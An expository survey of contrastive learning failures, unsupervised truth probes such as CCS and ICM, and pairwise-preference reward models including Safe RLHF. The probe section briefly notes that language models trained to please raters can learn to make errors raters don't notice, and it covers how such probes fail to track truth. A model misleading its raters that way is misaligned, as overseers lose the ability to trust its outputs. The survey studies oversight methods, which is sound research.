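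The team identified two causes by analysing networks without nonlinear steps. One is strong augmentation, meaning cropping and recolouring that alter an image a great deal. For an encoder that consists of a single weight matrix W, they showed that

rate of change of W = W × (D − A),

where D is the covariance of the differences between photographs and A is the covariance of the differences between views of the same photograph. (Both are weighted averages that emphasise the pairs the encoder finds hard.) If the views of one photograph differ more along some direction than separate photographs do, that direction is a poor guide to which views belong together, and its weights shrink. With D = 1 and A = 1.5, they fall to 0.7% of their starting size after 10 units of time. The proof treats D − A as fixed, although it changes during real training.

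The other cause appears in networks with more than one layer, even when augmentation is weak. Jing and colleagues proved that two adjacent linear layers gradually line up, after which each direction grows on its own. Let w be the combined strength of both layers along one direction and s the surplus of D over A there. A single layer would grow at a rate of s × w. When two layers contribute equally, the rate is

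rate of change of w = 2s × w².

Suppose s stays at 1 and two directions start with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01. By time 4.5, the stronger direction has reached 1.0 and the weaker one only 0.011. In a single layer, both would have grown 90-fold, and the ratio between them would still be 10. Extra layers therefore favour solutions that use few dimensions, although nothing in the loss rewards this.

In SimCLR, much of the dimensional collapse occurs in the projector, which engineers discard after training. When Jing and colleagues removed the projector, the collapse occurred in the encoder's 2,048-dimensional output instead. Linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet was 66.5% with the usual two-layer projector, 61.1% with a single linear layer, and 51.5% with no projector.

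Their analysis suggested that a linear projector mainly keeps some directions and drops others. DirectCLR does this without a trainable projector by sending only the first part of the encoder's output to the loss. It reached 62.7%, slightly better than the trained linear projector. A projector that could only rotate the embeddings reached 52.2%, barely better than using no projector, which also supports the analysis.

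DirectCLR's loss uses only selected numbers from the encoder's output, but the rest of the output is still useful because the encoder's last block has a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Gradients from the selected numbers pass back through the block and train all of its input channels, and the connection then carries those channels into the full output. The last block therefore acts as a nonlinear projector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their theory can't fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder.

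### The layer next to the loss

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* why an encoder's last layer can't protect the layers before it, as a projector does, when there is no projector. They compared singular values in the last two stages of encoders trained with and without a projector. Removing the projector caused a clear collapse in the last stage but hardly changed the stage before it. With a projector, the low values appeared in the projector's last layer. So the layer whose output enters the loss seems to lose dimensions whether it is in the encoder or the projector. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer does protect the layers before it, but engineers keep this layer and use its output, which has lost dimensions.

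The team also proved that if the inputs to a linear layer vary in every direction, its output can lose a direction completely only if the layer's weights cancel out along it. This led them to add a penalty that keeps the last layer's rows perpendicular and of length 1:

penalty = 0.1 × ‖WWᵀ − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. On ImageNet-100, it raised the accuracy of SimCLR without a projector from 45.82% to 46.82%. An earlier method, WeRank, applies such a penalty to the whole encoder and lowered accuracy to 44.68%.

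The one-point gain is small compared with the 15-point gap between Jing and colleagues' encoders with and without a projector, even allowing for the different datasets. Keeping the last layer's weights healthy probably recovers only a little of what a projector provides. The proof is also limited, because Manna and colleagues report that in practice the inputs to the last layer vary far more in some directions than in others. Weak variation in the inputs can produce nearly empty dimensions even if the weights are healthy.

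They also tested whether a projector helps simply because it forces information through fewer dimensions. They trained encoders without a projector and held part of the 512-dimensional output at zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.2% with 200 active dimensions and 84.7% with 480, so having fewer active dimensions lowered accuracy.

### Easy features that suppress others

Even an encoder that uses every dimension may rely on some of the features that identify a pair and ignore others, which is called feature suppression. For example, two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour without recognising the object. SimCLR recolours the crops largely to prevent this, and the embeddings are much worse without that step.

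Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built images in which they could control the competing features. In one set, they placed two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained SimCLR on these images and then tested how well a linear classifier could identify digits of each size from the embeddings.

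| Training method | Small digit, other digit 20 wide | Small digit, other digit 50 wide | Small digit, other digit 80 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 39.9% |
| Training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| No training | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 retained almost nothing about the small one, while accuracy on the large digit was 99.4%. The small digit was still legible, since a network trained with labels could recognize it, and its size relative to the image had not changed. The encoder could now find the matching view without using the small digit.

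In another experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how little information this takes by attaching a random number to each photograph as extra image channels, the same in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits of this number were enough for the encoder to ignore the photograph completely. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 different values, so in a batch of 1,024 photographs there is about a 97% chance that no other photograph shares a given one's number. The encoder can then solve nearly the whole matching task from the number alone, so using the picture would do little to reduce the loss further.

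Larger batches would make the random number less useful for telling images apart, but each additional bit doubles the batch size needed. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch. Other contrastive losses had the same weakness, and BYOL, which uses no negatives, also showed it in preliminary tests. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was affected far less, presumably because it can't reconstruct a picture from a random number.

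The team admits that these images are artificial, but the effect also appears elsewhere. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reproduced it with SimCLR and another contrastive method, MoCo-v2. The paper also reports that CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, performs poorly on a range of visual attributes.

### Why better optimisation doesn't remove shortcuts

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the best solutions to the contrastive softmax loss include encoders that suppress a feature and encoders that keep it. With very many negatives, the loss splits into two parts. One falls as the embeddings of an image's two views get closer together, and the other falls as embeddings spread more evenly over the sphere of possible directions. Suppose colour and shape are independent and each takes values spread evenly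 over such a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour then minimises both parts, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Since both have the same loss, which one is learned depends on the network's architecture and how it trains.

The assumption of evenly spread features is a strong one, so Robinson and colleagues also tested trained encoders. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. In a second set, where copies of a digit covered photographs of objects, encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to yield one that relied more on the easy feature.

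A lower temperature makes comparisons harder by giving more weight to the negatives that most resemble the query, and a special sampling rule can do so by picking such negatives more often. On Trifeature, both methods improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. In the extreme case, all the candidates for a query share its colour, so colour can't help to find the match. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, every optimal encoder then suppresses colour.

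They proposed implicit feature modification, which makes each comparison harder without choosing different images. It lowers the cosine of the true match by a small amount ε and raises the cosine of every negative by ε. Training then averages the loss on these altered scores with the ordinary loss. For example, at τ = 0.2, a match with a cosine of 0.9 and a single negative with a cosine of 0.5 have scores of 4.5 and 2.5, so the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. With ε = 0.1, the margin falls to 1 and the loss rises to 0.31. A pair that the encoder can already separate by an easy feature therefore keeps providing a training signal, and other features can help reduce the loss.

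On Trifeature, this improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. It takes two lines of code and no extra computation. The benefit on ordinary photographs was modest, with accuracy on ImageNet-100 rising only from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. The method helped more on scans of patients with lung disease, where the share of variation explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

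Augmentation remains the usual remedy, but it requires knowing in advance which feature to disturb. Recolouring images, for example, helps an encoder that will recognise objects but harms one that will sort ripe fruit from unripe. Jing and colleagues showed that very strong augmentation can also make some dimensions of the embedding collapse.

### What a contrastive score estimates

Van den Oord and colleagues worked out what the scores mean when an encoder avoids all of these problems and its scores are the best possible. Let c be the query and x a candidate. Write p(x) for how often x occurs in the whole collection, and p(x|c) for how often it occurs as a true match for c. Each set of N candidates contains one draw from p(x|c) and N − 1 draws from p(x).

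If candidate i is the true match, the probability of the whole set is p(x_i|c) multiplied by p(x_j) for every other candidate. Dividing by the product of all N values of p(x), which is the same whichever candidate is the match, leaves a ratio:

R_i = p(x_i|c) / p(x_i).

The probability that i is the true match is therefore R_i divided by the sum of all the ratios. The softmax gives exactly these probabilities if every e^(s_i) is proportional to R_i, so the best score is

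s(x, c) = log( p(x|c) / p(x) ) + a(c).

The term a(c) can take any value for each query, because it cancels in the softmax.

A score of 4 for one query and a score of 1 for another can therefore describe equally good matches. The ratio is also easy to misread, since it measures how much more common a candidate becomes once we know the query. A candidate that makes up 1% of the collection and 20% of the true matches has a ratio of 20 and a log ratio of 3.0. A rare one that makes up 0.01% of the collection and 0.5% of the matches has a ratio of 50 and a log ratio of 3.9. The rare candidate scores higher, although it is 40 times less likely to be the match. In SimCLR the scores must stay between −1/τ and 1/τ, which limits a(c), but a cosine of 0.7 still doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of similarity.

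The missing level, a(c), can be estimated by sampling many negatives, as *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) notes. R averages 1 over candidates drawn at random from the collection, so for an optimal encoder the average of e^s over those candidates is e^(a(c)). Training in both directions, so that each item serves as query and as candidate, also helps. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) shows that the log ratio plus a constant shared by all queries is then an optimal score.

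Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, fixed the level during training. They were interested in mutual information, which measures how much one item reveals about another and equals the average log ratio over true pairs. A free a(c) makes that average meaningless. Their anchor is an extra option, "none of these", together with training sets that contain no true match. With r for e^s and ν for the weight of the extra option, the model's probabilities become

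P(i is the match) = r_i / (ν + sum of r_j), P(none) = ν / (ν + sum of r_j).

Doubling every r now lowers the probability of "none", so the overall level of r affects the loss. Ryu and colleagues proved that the best r is exactly the ratio R, and their estimates of mutual information became much more accurate.

However, the anchor did not improve the encoders' performance on later tasks. A classifier trained on the embeddings learns its own thresholds from labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on the absolute level of the original scores. A search engine does depend on it when deciding whether its collection contains any match, because the highest-scoring candidate may still be a bad match.

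## A truth probe trained on contradictory statements

Contrastive losses leave the absolute level of a score undetermined. A truth probe trained without labels has a more basic problem, because its loss doesn't determine what the score measures.

Language models trained to imitate people repeat common misconceptions, and models trained to please raters can learn to make errors that the raters don't notice. A model's internal state may still separate true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for this separation without labels. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The training relies only on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

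### The loss and the first results

CCS works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the language model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. This should remove the trace of the word itself.
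4. Train a linear probe with a logistic output to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

With p_yes and p_no for the two probabilities, the loss for one pair is

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term rewards consistency. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything makes it zero, much as a constant encoder minimizes a loss that only rewards agreement. The second term rewards confidence and adds 0.25 for that answer. The second term would not be enough alone, because a probe could make it zero by answering 0 to everything, but the first term is then 1. With both terms, the constant answer with the lowest loss is 0.4, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Answering 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair of contradictory statements gives a loss of only 0.01.

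Swapping those two answers leaves the loss at 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to identify the true side without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, the claim that both are true must be false, so the side that claim falls on means "false".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had trained on nine of the sets, so the averages exclude it. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after an adjustment that balanced the two answers) and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels.

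In another test, the team put absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the test doesn't clearly show that CCS can find the right answer when a model states a false one.

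Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, reached 70.1% accuracy without any consistency loss when applied to the differences between the two activations of each pair. This result already cast doubt on the role of consistency.

### Zero loss for arbitrary features

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that features other than truth can also satisfy the consistency objective. Let h be any yes-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the probe outputs p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h. One output is always 1 and the other 0, so they sum to one, the smaller is zero, and the loss is zero. The probe's final answer to each question is h.

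Their second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p on any subset of the questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike, as in the corrected version that the team used. For a hundred questions, this gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers with the same loss.

These theorems allow any probe, but CCS uses a linear one, which can only find features that the activations represent linearly. The feature also has to flip between the two statements of a pair. Suppose half the prompts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". Both statements of a pair end in the same word, so the word alone doesn't distinguish them. The probe needs an exclusive or (XOR) of the word and the label, for example a feature that is true when a statement has "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed".

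Researchers disagreed about how readily language models represent such combinations. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant could detect two features with over 90% accuracy but their combination with at most 75%. Another noted that a probe gets about 75% by checking whether either feature is present. Several expected these combinations to be weaker in the activations than basic features. Truth is such a combination in CCS, because it depends on both the review and the word "positive" or "negative" after it.

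### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether training finds the wrong features in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained 50 probes per method from different random starting points. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA mostly detected the random word instead, and many of the CCS probes identified it with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

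Real datasets are unlikely to end in random words for fruit and buildings, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods accurately predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, while a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several mentions. As the team acknowledges, the probes might only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement, rather than represent her beliefs.

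A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts by topic but giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes repeated her wrong answers on new texts about companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. This failure is the most realistic of the three but also the least consistent. PCA mostly gave the right answers, and the instruction-trained T5 model didn't show the effect.

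### What normalisation and prompts can exclude

Normalisation removes only what all statements with the same final answer have in common. An activation that is 1 for every "positive" statement and −1 for every "negative" one has averages of 1 and −1 in the two groups, so subtracting each group's average leaves zero. Another activation might be 1 for "positive" with Banana and "negative" with Shed, and −1 for the other combinations. If each word follows half of the reviews, both averages are zero and the subtraction changes nothing. Truth follows the same pattern when half of the reviews are positive, so a normalisation that removed every pattern of this kind would remove truth too.

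*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This removes the distraction if the clusters separate the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs, but it would remove the answer if they separated positive reviews from negative ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried the method in some of their tests for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and concluded that it didn't overcome the difficulties they had found.

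A better prompt can also help. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got better results from Chinchilla after adding an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. They argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording. One could reply that the instruction may have caused the model to actively evaluate the statements, which Burns and colleagues had said CCS requires. But without labels, a user can't check which prompt worked best.

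Burns also argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting internet text requires tracking what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Extra consistency rules would exclude Banana and Shed but probably not these sets of beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues polled themselves and put more than 95% probability on CCS being unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% on the same conclusion for consistency-based methods in general.

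### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it, mostly at Anthropic, for pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text. It scores a set of true/false labels by

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its claim, all other labelled claims)) − contradictions.

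The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the model can infer each label from the others. Labels that follow one familiar concept, such as correct arithmetic, score high on it, but so do labels that are the same for every claim.

Logical rules are supposed to exclude that solution. For example, the claims "answer A is better than answer B" and "answer B is better than answer A" can't both be true. But the penalty for breaking these rules may be too small. Suppose four claims form two such pairs. If all four are labeled "true", the model might predict each label with probability 0.99, and the log probabilities would sum to −0.04. With the correct labels, it might predict each with probability 0.8, for a sum of −0.89. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the uniform labels have a penalty of 4. At α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues started with, the uniform labels score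 −6 and the correct ones −45.

Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. The search starts by labelling about eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and looks for contradictions. For each contradiction, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and chooses the pair with the highest score. It keeps the result if the total score has improved, and occasionally if it hasn't.

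Without the logical rules, the search almost always ended with the same label for every example on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The rule for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is weaker because it forbids marking two different answers as true but allows marking every answer false.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and compared these models with CCS probes and with models fine-tuned on existing labels.

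| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, is the solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA, is the answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca, which answer is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) |

They also trained a reward model on ICM's labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report that ICM also beat pretrained models and chatbots at labelling moral judgments.

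*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results by treating the pretrained model as a prior, so that the most coherent behaviour is the one with the highest overall probability under that prior. By the same reasoning, ICM shouldn't find a concept that the prior doesn't favour. Wen and colleagues confirmed this using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, where ICM did no better than guessing.

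### Replications and harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods achieve most of ICM's gains. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones. Using the model's own predictions as new examples, and making them consistent, closed 83 to 100%. A probe modelled on ICM performed about as well as CCS, so ICM's large lead in the table may come partly from fine-tuning the whole model.

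They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Knowing when to stop the search at its peak accuracy would require correct labels.

Another weakness of the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule uses the correct labels. The rule requires answers to the same question to share a predicted label if they share a true one. Once the model correctly labels one answer as false, the rule can extend that label to all the other false answers. The method that reached 90.9% is therefore not fully label-free.

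More data didn't help the simple methods much. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free runs didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but accuracy still didn't improve.

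Those datasets were also unusually favourable, with balanced labels, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several other methods. One of these reused a model's predictions as examples, and they ran it in place of ICM because it takes less compute. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The most prominent distractions did the most damage, like the easy features that image encoders learn first. On a set of political statements, almost every method's answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

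Unbalanced data was a bigger problem. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" statements are true and all the "No" statements are false, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did perform much worse in this case. Oddly, they performed as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, although the same argument applies.

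The team also tested whether a score could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the score correctly ranks a random malicious command against a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method trained on them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on a smaller one. Combining CCS with such easy labelled data, or combining many probes, helped only in some tests. In real use, people would also lack the correct labels needed to detect these failures.

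Later work uses unlabelled comparisons only to adjust a probe that was trained with labels. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, first fit a linear probe with correct labels, so the labels determine what it measures. They then give the model the same input with different instructions, such as "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer incorrect?", and find the few directions in which its activations change. Removing these directions from the probe makes it less sensitive to the wording. On negated questions held out from this step, AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a response is safe. In the tests on correct answers, a probe trained with labels under two response formats did about as well, so the main benefit is that the second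 format needs no labels.

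## Reward models learned from pairwise preferences

Unlike a truth probe's loss, a reward model's loss determines which end of the scale is good, because the model learns from human labels. But the labels don't determine where zero falls on that scale, and if they are too one-sided, they don't determine the distances between scores either.

### From pairs to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. An instruction-following language model writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the better one. Engineers then copy the model and add a layer that turns its last activations into a single number, the reward. They train the copy to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on the marked pairs.

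*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one, up to an additive constant. The proof's error bound has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is the chance that one answer beats the other. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0099 for a pair that splits 99 to 1, so lopsided pairs reveal little about the size of the reward gap. The paper recommends comparing answers of similar quality.

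The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires score gaps to add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that break this rule. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even with a larger network.

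### The missing zero

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The paper's first lemma confirms that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. A second lemma extends this to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength τ. The best possible language model then gives each answer the probability

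π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and τ is 1, rewards of 5 and 3 lead to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do rewards of −95 and −97.

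*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such freedom matters. A use of the reward is safe if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt passes this test, and so does the reinforcement learning described above.

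Training on pairwise preferences leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt, so a fixed threshold for accepting or refusing answers is unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* therefore calls for a separate calibration step, which converts scores into probabilities, before using a reward model as a safety gate. Comparing rewards across prompts is unreliable for the same reason. A developer might sort a chatbot's answers by reward to find the prompts it handles worst, but a score of 2 on one prompt and −1 on another may reflect only the prompts' different constants. A single network produces both constants, so they may not differ wildly, but the training data do not determine the difference.

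For a single prompt, a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score keeps the same ranking if either score shifts by a constant, but other combinations may not. For example, if one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 3 and 4, ranking them by the lower of their two scores puts the second answer ahead by 3 to 1. Adding 10 to both safety scores puts the first answer ahead by 5 to 3. Even a plain sum gives more weight to the quality on which raters agree more, because the gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently raters choose the same answer. A win rate of 98% gives a gap of 3.9, while a win rate of 73% gives a gap of 1.

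Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, with raters who compare recordings of their behaviour. If raters compare only complete runs, the same constant can be added to every run's total reward without changing the comparisons, and a run's reward can be divided among its steps in more than one way. (Raters of chatbots compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant.) If raters also compare fragments of runs, including empty ones, the constant can no longer be added, because an empty fragment has a total reward of zero. Even then, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for events that could not happen during data collection, which matters if an agent moves from a simulator to the real world.

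These results assume unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The mistakes are useful because their frequency reveals how much two outcomes differ in value, while perfect raters would reveal only which is better. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. A coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. If the outcomes are instead worth 0, 1 and 1.5, the coin flip is worth only 0.75 and the middle outcome is better. Perfect comparisons between the outcomes are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the best action when chance plays a part.

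### Scores that never settle

When one answer wins every comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum. The loss is only 0.000045 at a reward margin of 10, but a larger margin would still lower it.

Ford showed in 1957 exactly when finite best-fitting strengths exist. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) restates his condition as a requirement that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item. If one group wins every comparison with the other, doubling the strengths of all its members makes the observed results more probable, so no finite strengths are best. If the two groups are never compared, the data give no basis for rating one against the other.

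Suppose answer A beats answer B in three of four comparisons, B beats answer C in all four, and A and C are never compared. The best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is log 3, or about 1.1, but C's score falls without limit because C has no wins. If one label changes so that C wins one of its four comparisons, the gap between B and C also becomes 1.1, and the scores of A, B and C are 2.2, 1.1 and 0.

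In sports and taste tests, statisticians can check for this problem before fitting a model. Butler and Whelan (2000) give an algorithm in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that finds the pairs whose estimated win probability is 0 or 1, so that ordinary methods can estimate the rest. They note that when a fitting program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the scores don't exist.

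Preference data for language models are much sparser than a sports league's results. If raters judge each pair once and every answer has its own free score, the winner has won all its comparisons, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite. A reward model avoids this only because the same network scores every answer, so conflicting labels on similar answers can limit the gaps. Butler and Whelan's link to logistic regression shows that scores still diverge whenever some setting of the weights orders every training pair correctly. A large network can often find such a setting, and the size of its scores then depends on when training stops. In DPO, the same unlimited margin applies directly to a language model's probabilities.

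### Centring and reference answers

The simplest way to fix the zero is by convention, for example by requiring the scores to average zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers a family of such rules and notes that Ford's condition is still necessary under all of them. Fixing the zero by convention therefore does not prevent infinite gaps between scores.

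Reward centring applies this idea to language models. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier teams made the average reward for each prompt zero to reduce variance, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. By the second lemma, centring can't change the best policy, so any benefit must come from steadier training. A centred score of zero marks only the average of the sampled answers, so three answers with scores of −1, 0 and 1 may all be dangerous.

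A reference point matters more when the training objective rewards the model for lowering its own scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) aims to train a reward model that doesn't overrate bad answers. Its method samples several answers, picks the one with the highest reward, and trains the reward model to lower that reward while still fitting the preference labels. Without a reference point, this objective would have a degenerate optimum, because subtracting an ever larger constant from all rewards would lower the objective without limit and leave the preference loss unchanged. The method avoids this by measuring each reward relative to the average reward of a fixed reference policy, so any constant shift cancels out.

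On a summarisation task, they took the summary with the highest reward from several candidates and compared it with one written by a person. The selected summary won 39.2% of the time with the new reward model, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. These win rates measure the whole method, of which the reference point is only one part.

### Safety labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, needed a meaningful zero because they wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared answers to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For a pair in which the first answer is the more harmful, with costs c₁ and c₂, the cost model's loss is

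loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁ × c₁) − log σ(s₂ × c₂),

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. If both answers are safe and their costs are −1 and −3, the loss is 0.49. Raising both costs by 4 leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but increases the total to 4.49.

Dai and colleagues show that each safety label is equivalent to comparing the answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The labels therefore set the zero point of the cost scale but don't limit the differences between costs. Safe answers are always judged less harmful than the imaginary answer. If they are also judged less harmful in every comparison with unsafe answers, Ford's condition fails and their best-fitting costs are negative infinity.

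The zero lets reinforcement learning adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness automatically. A multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The team ran three rounds of this process on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, with new answers and labels each time. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The cost models ranked 74 to 76% of test pairs correctly. They classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

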